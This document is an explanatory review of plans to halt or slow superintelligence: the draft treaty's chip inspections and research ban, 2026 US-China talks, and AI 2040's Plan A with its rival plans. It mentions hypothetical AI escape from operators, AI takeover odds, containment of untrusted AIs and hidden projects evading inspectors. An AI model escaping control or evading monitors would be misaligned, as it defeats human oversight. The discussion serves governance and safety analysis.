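*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024) divides a similar plan into three phases. Phase 0, "Safety", is meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, mainly through laws and licences that countries could introduce right away. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions to keep rivalry between states from destroying the ban. Phase 2, "Flourishing", uses the time to develop a science of intelligence that would let people build and control powerful AI. Starting with national laws is quicker than waiting for a treaty, but a country that restricts only its own companies may soon lose its lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused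 alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

### Declared computing and hidden computing

Inspectors would have to check what declared chips are doing and find chips that nobody has declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods for overseeing AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test some of this technology.

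Devices attached to chips are useful mainly for detecting secret work in declared data centres, since nobody can attach one to a chip they have not found. Whistleblowers can help both to detect such work and to find secret data centres, because an employee may know about either.

The operator of declared chips would tell inspectors which jobs the chips had run, and with what code and data. Inspectors could repeat some of those jobs and compare the results. They could also measure electricity use and heat to see whether the chips had done more work than the operator reported. Another method is to connect the chips with slow cables, which would prevent them from training a model but still let them run a finished one, because training with the algorithms of 2025 requires chips to exchange far more data. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch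 them off.

Inspectors would need to be on site at first. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop on-chip controls that could resist a capable government. They accept less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. Governments would probably insist on this, but a military site is an obvious place to hide forbidden work.

The draft's distinction between training and running a model has become less useful since 2025. Scher and colleagues wrote that simply running the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem to advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later, models at OpenAI and Anthropic were doing much of the companies' research. Inspectors would now have to find out what a running model was working on, which is harder than recognising a training run and could expose a great deal of private information. Scher and colleagues foresaw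 this problem and gave it as a reason not to wait.

Hidden chips are harder to deal with. Governments could go through sales records, look for unexplained electricity use, question the technicians who build data centres, and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. They would have to be very thorough. For example, if the world had 20 million H100s and inspectors accounted for 99.5 percent of them, 100,000 would still be missing.

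New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Taiwan's diplomatic status complicates a treaty, but Taiwan already accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

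This concentration may not last. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Chinese companies have ordered few of the Nvidia chips that the United States still lets them buy, as they try to build their own supply chain. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks they are probably many years behind. If they catch up, inspectors will have to monitor a second chip industry in China, one of the two countries that most need to check on each other.

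### When a government refuses inspection

Suppose American intelligence suspects that China has a secret data centre. Under the draft agreement, the United States could ask for an explanation, and China would have to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer it within five days. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the United States could ask for a challenge inspection. China would have to open the site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision to inspect it. But the council decides by consensus, so China, as a member, could block the inspection. The United States could likewise block an inspection of an American site.

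Baruch wanted to abolish the veto over punishment, whereas the draft gives each leading power a veto over the inspection itself. This is probably realistic, since neither country is likely to sign an agreement that would let the other send inspectors wherever it liked. But it would make the two countries with the most advanced AI the hardest to inspect.

A party with credible evidence of a violation can still act alone. It should normally try sanctions and similar measures first. As a last resort, the draft authorises "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on data centres. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards. Scher and colleagues say openly that the threat of these actions is central to the agreement.

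Their precedents include the Stuxnet computer virus, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges and was reportedly the work of the United States and Israel, and both countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, whatever the two governments had promised in a treaty. The threat of force is therefore more credible against smaller states. The United States and China would hold back mainly because each knows that if it cheats and the other finds out, both will probably return to the race.

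A state that wants to withdraw must give a year's notice and, before leaving, hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and the equipment for making more. It can still face Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to exit are hard to maintain in practice, citing North Korea. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but leave them out of the draft.

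### How large is a dangerous project?

Two components of the roadmaps, the friendly AI grown from a small seed and the international authority, work best under opposite conditions.

If a dangerous AI needs huge data centres, inspectors can find them, but a small group could not build a friendly guardian AI either, because it would need the same data centres and a government's permission to use them. Any guardian AI would therefore have to be an official project. Scher and colleagues mention a globally monitored project of this kind as a possible condition for ending the halt.

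If a seed AI can be small, a friendly group has a chance of building one, but so does every careless or hostile group. Counting chips would no longer work, so the authorities would have to watch research and researchers instead. They might also stop the friendly group, since its computers would look the same as everyone else's.

Better algorithms could also reduce the computing a dangerous project needs while a treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement a year, taken from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. That study's range runs from slightly less than twofold to slightly more than fivefold a year. The higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is tenfold.

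The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of these sources. Suppose a forbidden capability needs 100,000 chips today, and the requirement falls by a factor r each year. The time until it needs only N chips is

t = ln(100,000 / N) ÷ ln(r).

The sixfold column is a middle case between the threefold and tenfold estimates.

| Chips needed | Chance of finding them, according to Scher and colleagues | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Tenfold a year |
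|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably good | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1 year |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2 years |
| 100 | Possibly poor | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3 years |
| 16 | No duty to declare them | 8.0 years | 4.9 years | 3.8 years |

If the number of chips required fell 1.8-fold a year, near the bottom of the study's range, it would take nearly 12 years to reach 100.

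The calculation assumes that chips get no faster and that nobody trains for longer. If either changed, a hidden project would need fewer chips and the times would be shorter. The times would be longer if better algorithms kept helping small systems less than large ones. Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. By one estimate, the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing requirement about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. The compact, brain-like design that Steven Byrnes expects would make the table irrelevant, because it might run on a single graphics card.

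On these figures, a regime that only counted chips might work for between a few years and a little over a decade. Scher and colleagues want one that could last several decades.

### Forbidding research

This is why the draft also bans research. In the same example, a forbidden capability would still need at least 100 chips in thirty years only if algorithms improved by no more than about 26 percent a year. At the threefold rate, they improve by 200 percent a year. A ban would have to slow progress enormously, though it would not have to stop every discovery.

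The draft restricts four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- ways of training an AI outside monitored facilities or of avoiding the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An office within the technical body would decide which projects to ban and which to allow under supervision. No party could fund, publish, teach or host banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted.

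Officials could check for violations of the ban by interviewing former AI researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside high-risk organisations. This might be practical for the technical staff of the leading AI companies, whom Scher and colleagues estimate at roughly 5,000. It would be much harder for the about 70,000 people who attend the main AI conferences, and hopeless for the millions who know the basics.

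Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a different approach to AI might require only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The ban would therefore work best against large teams improving known methods, and least well against a small group with a new idea. It could still slow that group, because ideas spread less easily when nobody can publish them, and because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. But other scientists would also have less opportunity to notice that a project was dangerous.

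The best argument for the ban is that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those instead. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong. Watching several thousand specialists is far less intrusive than watching everyone who owns a computer.

But the ban would have serious drawbacks, and Scher and colleagues themselves call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea". One drawback is that it would limit free speech. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case.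 Similar rules for AI would affect a much larger field, in which many people already know the main methods.

The history of cryptography suggests how such rules can fail. Until 1996, the United States controlled the export of strong encryption software as a weapon. By then, PGP, an encryption program Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, had already spread around the world. Like a program, a better training algorithm is easy to copy once somebody has written it down.

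Scher and colleagues hope the ban would do negligible damage outside AI, which seems too optimistic about hardware. By their own account, some processes used to make AI chips also make smartphone chips, so banning advances in manufacturing could hold back ordinary electronics. Banning more efficient AI chips would also keep data centres using more electricity than they need. This is partly intended, because efficient data centres are easier to hide.

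The ban could also make the halt harder to end. Governments are supposed to lift the halt once researchers know how to give a superintelligence safe goals, but safety researchers would have to work on small or old models. Their research into how a model works may also show how to make it more capable. If officials banned that research, the halt could last longer than anyone intended, but allowing it would let some forbidden progress continue.

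### What governments had agreed by December 2026

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for discussing AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Scher and colleagues list a channel like this among their immediate steps, and it could be useful if, for example, an AI system that had escaped its operators attacked computers in the other country and the attack looked like a government operation. The agreement is barely the start of a control regime, since neither government agreed to limit or declare anything or to allow inspections.

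The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports what Bessent expected from the talks on 10 November: the two countries would exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. Shared testing methods could one day help inspectors agree on what counts as a dangerous model, but exchanging them does not oblige anyone to run the tests or act on the results.

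Later that month, Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and announced on his return that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them, or how they would apply. Until the governments supply those details, the announcement is only an intention to negotiate, but it is a notable change for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the AI race.

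Bessent also said that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. This agreement at least has a defined scope, but it concerns how armies use AI and would not slow the development of superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would check compliance. Checking would be very difficult even with inspectors, because a commander who approves every recommendation within a second is formally involved, and an outsider would have trouble showing that the machine had made the decision.

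Meanwhile, the United States was still trying to stay ahead. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. The draft agreement would require the United States to give up that lead, as the Baruch Plan would have required it to give up its bombs.

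The White House accord is a voluntary agreement, signed in September, between the American government and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a timetable from a meeting on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a process for stopping the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027.

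Of all these arrangements, the accord comes closest to inspection, because it has auditors and deadlines. But the companies choose and pay the auditors, and the accord does not limit the size of training runs or apply to any Chinese company. It may help a future treaty mainly because companies that already keep records of what their models do, and are used to showing them to outsiders, would be easier for international inspectors to check.

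## AI 2040: a roadmap worked out year by year

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, tells a story in which the American and Chinese governments agree in 2029 to limit AI and maintain the agreement long enough to delay superintelligence until 2040. The two governments have not yet made such an agreement. The plan is the most detailed recent roadmap, with yearly chapters and more than a dozen supplements on subjects from chip inspection to the governance of space.

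The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out the plan and predicts what would happen if they did, but the authors don't expect them to. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide to the scenario and its supplements, reports that five of the six authors put the chance of something like Plan A at between 3 and 15 percent. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, gives a range of 5 to 20 percent. All five authors think a race at nearly full speed is the most likely course, with estimates from 25 to 50 percent.

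AI 2040 is a story because its authors believe most AI policy proposals turn out not to work once somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. But Richard Ngo, who commented on drafts, complained that the format makes it hard for readers to tell which events the authors want and which they included for realism. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* that many readers had the same problem.

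### Four principles

The first principle is to buy time. Governments prohibit the rapid intelligence explosion that could follow once AI does all AI research, and progress continues at a more ordinary pace. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says this would give society longer to prepare for superintelligence and to solve the problems it brings.

The second is total research transparency. Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders could then notice a dangerous method, or a model that someone had secretly trained to serve one person. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an old and simple idea, an arms control deal, and argues that openness is attractive mainly because it lets people find out what is frightening and stop doing it.

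The third principle, wide diffusion, largely follows from the first two. When progress is slow and methods are public, dozens of companies in many countries can catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president ends up controlling the only powerful AI.

The fourth is reversibility. If the deal breaks down, the world should return to roughly where it was before. AI 2040 therefore calls for progress to come from more chips rather than better algorithms, because a government can destroy a data centre but nobody can recall an algorithm that has leaked.

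Transparency also helps anyone running a hidden project. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates, for three degrees of openness, how much of the world's progress such a project could use and how much safety-relevant information would reach the wider world.

| Policy | Progress that hidden projects could use | Safety information available outside |
|---|---|---|
| Companies publish their algorithms and training code | 38% | 90% |
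| Selected auditors see everything and publish redacted reports | 24% | 40% |
| Auditors see everything and reveal almost nothing | 7% | 0% |

AI 2040 chooses the first policy. It argues that hidden projects will be too small to do much with what they learn, and that it is better to have thousands of outsiders checking the companies' work than to trust one closed group of inspectors.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader instead wanted legal restrictions on publishing AI research, like those on military radar. Another participant objected that if only American and Chinese inspectors knew about a very efficient way to build superintelligence, each government could use it in secret without the other finding out. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad but still preferred secrecy because it would delay the discovery of such a method.

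### From the deal to 2040

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law that changes little |
| 2028 | AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election |
| 2029 | The United States proposes a deal and China accepts |
| 2030 | AI research restarts under the four principles |
| 2032 | The economy grows by about 50 percent in one year |
| 2035 | AI equals the best human experts in every field, and governments stop raising the limit on its abilities |
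| 2038–39 | Researchers turn alignment (giving AI the goals people intend) into a science, and people begin to trust AIs |
| 2040 | Governments hand some powers to AIs, and work towards superintelligence resumes |

The deal's first-year rules are deliberately crude so that each side can easily check compliance. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and the two countries inspect each other's sites. All new training stops, but companies can still run their existing models because each side fits the other's data centres with devices that would reveal a new training run. By the end of the year, most other countries have joined.

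Training restarts in 2030 in monitored data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the roadmap's text but is not one of its six authors, explains the next steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The existing companies still train the models and sell their services, but under a capability ceiling that the United States and China raise together at the same rate. In 2035 they hold it at the level of the best humans. The plan relies on containing these AIs, since nobody yet knows whether their goals are safe.

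Enormous numbers of them then work on aligning more powerful systems. In the best case, they replace today's models with a different kind of AI whose goals people can prove something about. Nobody knows how much work that would take or how much the plan would supply. Alexander speaks of tens of billions of researcher-years, while co-author Eli Lifland gives Plan A one million in his comparison of plans.

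Around 2040, once people are very sure of the AIs' goals, governments give them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer". An American president or Chinese leader would still set policy, but an AI would control the nuclear weapons and refuse to launch them for someone attempting a coup. By this stage people have handed over so much control that they could no longer shut the AIs down. Yudkowsky's early plan started with a guardian AI of this kind, which this roadmap introduces only at the end. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards, though Alexander says the speed is for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would let them take that long.

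### How many chips would stay hidden

According to Alexander, AI 2040 projects that the search for existing chips will find 98.5 percent of them. Hamamoto reports that in the scenario's main text, each side is confident the other is hiding no more than about 1 percent. The search is mostly bookkeeping. Companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips report first. Within a year, inspectors account for every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's AI computing power, or about 2,800 H100s. They cannot trace about 1 percent of sales, mainly because some smugglers kept no record of their customers and some owners have retired their chips. Half of these chips turn up in data centres that satellites have photographed, and the governments offer money and an amnesty for the rest.

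If 2,800 H100s are 0.001 percent of the total, the world has about 280 million, and a hidden 1 percent is 2.8 million. The institute's stricter draft treaty is meant to catch clusters of more than 16. The plans differ because *AI 2040* does not expect a hidden project to get far on a small share of the world's chips. In a reply to a reader of Mowshowitz's post, a member of the team wrote that a hidden project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. It would also struggle to use the legal expert-level AIs for its research, since monitors would be watching what people asked of them.

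The team calculates that the hidden 1.5 percent would need "somewhere north of a decade" to give its owner a decisive advantage. The scenario runs for eleven years after the deal, so the margin may be thin. In its reply, the team puts the chance that a hidden project reaches expert-level AI undetected before 2040 at around 10 percent. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the chance that one overtakes the deal, or comes close enough to force the other side to respond, at about 20 percent. *Additional research for Plan A* admits "substantial uncertainty" about this part and says team members had different intuitions while writing it.

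A reader asked what would happen if the hidden project worked on a brain-like design of the kind Steven Byrnes expects. The team replied that sudden improvements this large that also work on little hardware have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. That is a fair reason to consider such a breakthrough unlikely in any particular year, but if one did appear, the hidden project's 30-fold disadvantage in chips would no longer protect anyone.

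Inspection would be cheap compared with the data centres themselves. 80,000 Hours estimates that the first devices would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that inspection would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. The more advanced devices do not exist yet, though Alexander thinks they could be ready in one or two years. That wait is one reason the scenario starts with a halt to all training, which is easier to check.

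### Why the authors do not want to wait longer

The dangers of going too fast are familiar by now, but Alexander also lists four dangers of going too slowly.

The deal could collapse. The START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before Russia and the United States let them lapse in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. One of the authors estimates that an agreement like Plan A has about a 50 percent chance of breaking down or seriously weakening in its first ten years. If the yearly chance were constant, it would be nearly 7 percent, and the deal would have about a 47 percent chance of lasting the eleven years from 2029 to 2040 and about a 12 percent chance of lasting thirty years.

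These precedents are selective, since the less demanding Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted much longer. The 50 percent figure is a judgement, and someone who expected the agreement to last a century would have much less reason to hurry.

Hidden projects also keep advancing during a delay, and a dangerous AI needs less and less hardware. Once a university's computers are enough, two governments that distrust each other can no longer make a deal that either could verify. Alexander thinks some cheap measures could slow this down, but stopping it altogether might take authoritarian-looking measures or a general slowdown in economic progress.

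Alexander's last category of danger is everything else, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and mirror bacteria. He is not very worried about these over five years, but they add up during a long delay. Binder modelled this trade-off between state risks and a step risk. Alexander thinks that if these dangers were the only reason to hurry, a delay of decades would be acceptable. He sets an earlier date because the deal is fragile.

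A further argument concerns how people spend the time. According to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, five years could reduce the risk more than ten if they went better in three respects:

- Researchers get a lot of help from capable AIs. Safety might need hundreds or thousands of years of progress at human speed, which no treaty could provide.
- They study the right kind of AI. Most results from a long pause before the invention of the transformer would have been useless for today's models.
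- Companies can afford a "safety tax", meaning the use of a less efficient but safer method. For instance, many current models reason in words that people can read. If a design with unreadable reasoning were more efficient, both countries could ban it and make up the difference with extra chips.

One author gives a "great future" a 95 percent chance if governments carry out Plan A well for ten years. The same author gives it 50 percent under a ten-year slowdown that only caps computing power, with no exception for safety research, and 20 percent with no slowdown. Lifland's estimate for Plan A is only 42 percent. His figure also covers clumsier versions of the plan, but the gap is large enough to show that the authors disagree widely about how much good it would do.

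### The danger of stockpiled chips

Under Plan A, the world stops using chips to build superintelligence but keeps making more chips. By 2034 in the scenario, the world's computing power equals 60 billion H100s, more than 200 times the total in the first year of the deal. If the agreement failed then, the race would restart at a much higher speed than in 2029.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the pause is unstable because of the chips and the efficient software that governments have banned. A project that secretly switched to the banned software could have superintelligence within a week. Anyone who feared a rival might do this would be tempted to do it first. As a side effect of the third principle, the number of companies and countries with enough chips to try it would also rise through the 2030s.

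AI 2040 proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. If the deal breaks down, neither country can defend data centres so close to its rival, but each can wreck its own as it leaves. Both then fall back on a smaller reserve of chips, which they have agreed on in advance and which reflects the balance between them before the deal. If the data centres were far from the rival's territory, an owner might try to keep them, and the two countries might fight over them. Kokotajlo also mentions switches that would let each country disable the other's new data centres.

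Destroying data centres deals with the chips better than with the software, since people would still know how to use a banned method. A government also might not go through with it. In the scenario, AIs and robots do about 85 percent of all work by value in 2035, so destroying the data centres would ruin both economies. That gives the two governments a strong reason to keep the deal, but also a reason to hesitate if it fails, and a week's delay might be too long.

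### Sabotage, shutdown and the race

AI 2040 compares Plan A with other things the United States might do in 2029. Plan B is to sabotage China's AI programme. Plan C is for the leading American company to use some of its lead for safety work, and Plan C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is to race, and Plan S is to shut down frontier development indefinitely. The table gives Lifland's estimates, which he describes as rough, and the range of the authors' odds that each plan happens. Takeoff here is the time from an AI that can automate programming to one that could seize control.

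| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: use up the lead | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |
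| S: shutdown | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

In Plan B, the president merges the main American laboratories into one project and offers its AI to friendly countries. Other governments have no satisfactory way to check that the project is safe, because the Americans will not admit foreign inspectors. Each side attacks the other's computers, then its buildings. By 2031 the president's advisers offer a choice between handing control to the AIs and a wider war. AI 2040 concedes that sabotage might gain more time than Plan C. It ranks Plan B well below Plan A because Plan B risks war and because a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the safety work.

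They are much more sympathetic to Plan S, and one of them said in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that it might even be better than Plan A. It is simpler, so inexperienced regulators would have fewer chances to get it wrong. But *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a pause will almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and that the longer it lasts, the greater the chance that someone secretly builds superintelligence. When it ended, researchers would have learned less about safety than under Plan A, because they would have had only old models to study.

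But Plan A has the same even chance of failing within ten years. If it fails, people will know more about safety but may also have far more powerful AI and many more chips. The case for preferring Plan A therefore depends on whether the new knowledge outweighs the new danger, and whether the data centres are really destroyed.

One participant in the discussion suggested a version of Plan S that would be harder to reverse, in which governments would destroy many of the existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. If the agreement then collapsed, the participant thought rebuilding the industry would take 10 to 20 years, long enough to negotiate another deal. One author answered that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make cheating more rewarding, because 100,000 hidden chips, which would matter little among billions, could be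 decisive if almost no others existed. The participant replied that chips seem to wear out after about five years, that spies would probably discover the project, and that a secret superintelligence would find it harder to conquer a world without robots and drone armies. None of these replies is certain, but the last points to a real weakness of Plan A, which fills the world with robots.

People who favour a long halt also say what the extra time would be for. The same participant hoped the great powers of 2126 might be as friendly as France and Germany are today, and would handle AI better. Another wanted to use the time to make people more intelligent through genetic technology. The author who replied thought raising the intelligence of the whole population would take at least 40 years. He also doubted it would help much, since many of the people now racing to build superintelligence are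 already very intelligent.

### Would China agree?

In the scenario, Chinese leaders already worry about unemployment, unrest and uncontrolled AI. They are also losing the race and fear what the United States might do if it won. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit them.

The deal favors the United States over China, however. Hamamoto reports that it gives the United States 35 percent of computing power and robots, China 20 percent and the rest of the world 45 percent. One critic whom Mowshowitz discusses believes that China might accept equality in AI but would refuse any agreement that made American superiority permanent. Mowshowitz thinks that if this is right, there may be no deal that both countries would sign, because even a wise American government could not offer equality without getting a lot in return.

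He adds that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them, and that both countries would have a lot to gain. Some treaties did look impossible at first, but the Baruch Plan also offered both sides a lot and failed over much the same problem.

### A government that makes no mistakes

AI 2040 assumes that the American government will choose wisely, while every other country will behave realistically and cheat when it has reason to. This is a large assumption. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that a president would connect AI with China in the way the plan requires, and found it strange that the government doesn't take over the AI companies in any of the scenarios. If a president believed that superintelligence was near and as dangerous as a weapon, leaving it in private hands would be hard to defend, and the government already has legal ways to take control.

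Carrying out the plan might be harder than adopting it. The participant who wanted to dismantle the chip industry imagined regulators trying to slow algorithmic progress. In this scenario, an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its AI more pleasant to use. Some academics suspect that the model has become more intelligent, but the American regulator has only 200 staff, who also handle complaints about bias and about the effect of ocean data centres on fish. By the time anyone acts, several other companies have copied the method. The participant guessed that such rules could slow progress by half at most.

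AI 2040 expresses the hope that AI will improve government. It describes systems that would forecast the effects of policies so reliably that voters and politicians would learn to trust them. Such systems might help in the 2030s, but they would come too late for the decision in 2029, which has to be made correctly without them.

Mowshowitz cites the 2020 pandemic as evidence that governments can do things that seemed unthinkable a few months earlier, such as closing most businesses and handing out trillions of dollars. It is good evidence that they can act quickly in a crisis, but it is less encouraging about whether they can make careful technical decisions for ten years, which Plan A also requires.

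### Power over chips and over everything else

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that inspectors could leave ordinary computers alone, in reply to critics who regard any control over computing as the start of a dictatorship. The largest model trained so far on chips in scattered locations is about 0.1 percent of the size of a leading model. By the plan's estimate, training a leading model on phones and personal computers would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, which nobody could organise in secret.

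That is a strong reply for now, but it depends on how fast algorithms improve. If they improve threefold each year, the rate used in the draft treaty, a task that needs 5 percent of the world's devices today would need only 0.05 percent in a little over four years. The plan keeps inspectors out of people's homes only as long as governments hold back progress in algorithms, which the overworked regulators in the Indian example were failing to do.

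AI 2040 also treats concentrated power as a danger, and its design avoids a single world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, and everyone can see whether it does so properly. The benefits are shared unevenly. Hamamoto reports that American adults each receive a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, while people elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000. AI 2040 calls this a concession to political reality. Most of the remaining 45 percent of computing power goes mainly to countries with nuclear weapons, data centres or chip factories, so a poor country with none of these would have little say in a future that nobody could later undo.

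### If superintelligence is not close

Plan A makes sense only if superintelligence would otherwise arrive soon. Mowshowitz agrees with the critics on this. He thinks that anyone who doesn't expect it should oppose the plan, and that carrying it out needlessly would have real downsides. Alexander writes that he is "wrong about everything" if AI brings only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s. A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how the plan would adapt to slower progress, and guessed that mistakes would at least do less harm in a world of ordinary technology than in one with superintelligence.

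The economic forecasts have drawn the most ridicule. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute called growth of 50 percent in a single year close to science fantasy, since even 50 percent over five years would be extraordinary for a rich country. Slower growth would leave less money for the dividend, giving voters less reason to tolerate the plan. It would not affect the case for inspecting data centres, which depends on what AI can do rather than how quickly businesses adopt it.

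Some of the plan's measures would also do more economic harm than others if the premise were wrong. Keeping a register of chips and developing inspection devices would waste a few billion dollars. A worldwide halt to training, followed by an order to put new data centres in Mongolia, could cause a stock market crash. A government unsure of the premise could start with the register and wait for better evidence before doing the rest.

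### Starting with American companies

In the scenario, the agreement with China comes before any serious regulation in the United States. The team has since moved partway towards an easier first step. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies rely so heavily on American progress that slowing the United States would also slow China.

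In August 2026 the team published several ways of doing this, including a temporary pause on improving the most capable models and a rule that companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power to serve outside customers. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half of their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting that share to about 10 percent. Congress could do this without trusting or inspecting anyone in China, and a later president could reverse it. It is less clear how much time this would gain, because Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A Chinese company that relied on copying American models should slow down as it neared their level, but one that could keep improving without them would then take the lead.

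## Permanent tyranny, and plans without a central controller

A power able to find and stop every dangerous project on Earth could also find and stop everyone who wanted to remove it. This is the most serious objection to the centralised plans, and it becomes stronger the more effective they are. If a tyrant took control of a world authority that had prevented every catastrophe for fifty years, there might be nobody outside its reach to resist.

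The economist Bryan Caplan set out the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom and Ćirković edited. He defines a totalitarian government as one that tries to remake human nature and so has to control almost every part of life. His main examples are Nazi Germany, the Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the main ones did not last very long. Caplan asks whether their short duration was inevitable or just lucky.

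### How the dictatorships ended

He thinks it was mostly luck, for the following reasons:

1. Ordinary people did not overthrow these regimes. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home, and Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people. Nazi rule ended because foreign armies defeated Germany.
2. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened when new leaders took over. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, Deng Xiaoping in effect returned farming to private hands, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms snowballed until the Soviet Union broke up.
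3. Foreign example helped to change the minds of people at the top. Senior officials were especially likely to see other countries for themselves, and they could tell that people there were richer and happier.
4. A regime can shut out foreign example by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it stops learning from other countries and falls behind, until one of them can remove it at little risk.
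5. A world government would have no neighbours. Its officials would see no better way of life, no foreign army could invade, and it could stagnate for centuries without falling behind anyone.

Caplan thinks better cameras alone would probably not make totalitarian rule last longer, because after Stalin the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The main threat to the regime came from officials who hid their doubts until they reached the top. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep such people out of the ruling party, and about medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. Since 2008, surveillance has become more like those brain scans, because an AI can read everything an official writes and look for signs of doubt. No secret police force ever had the staff to do that.

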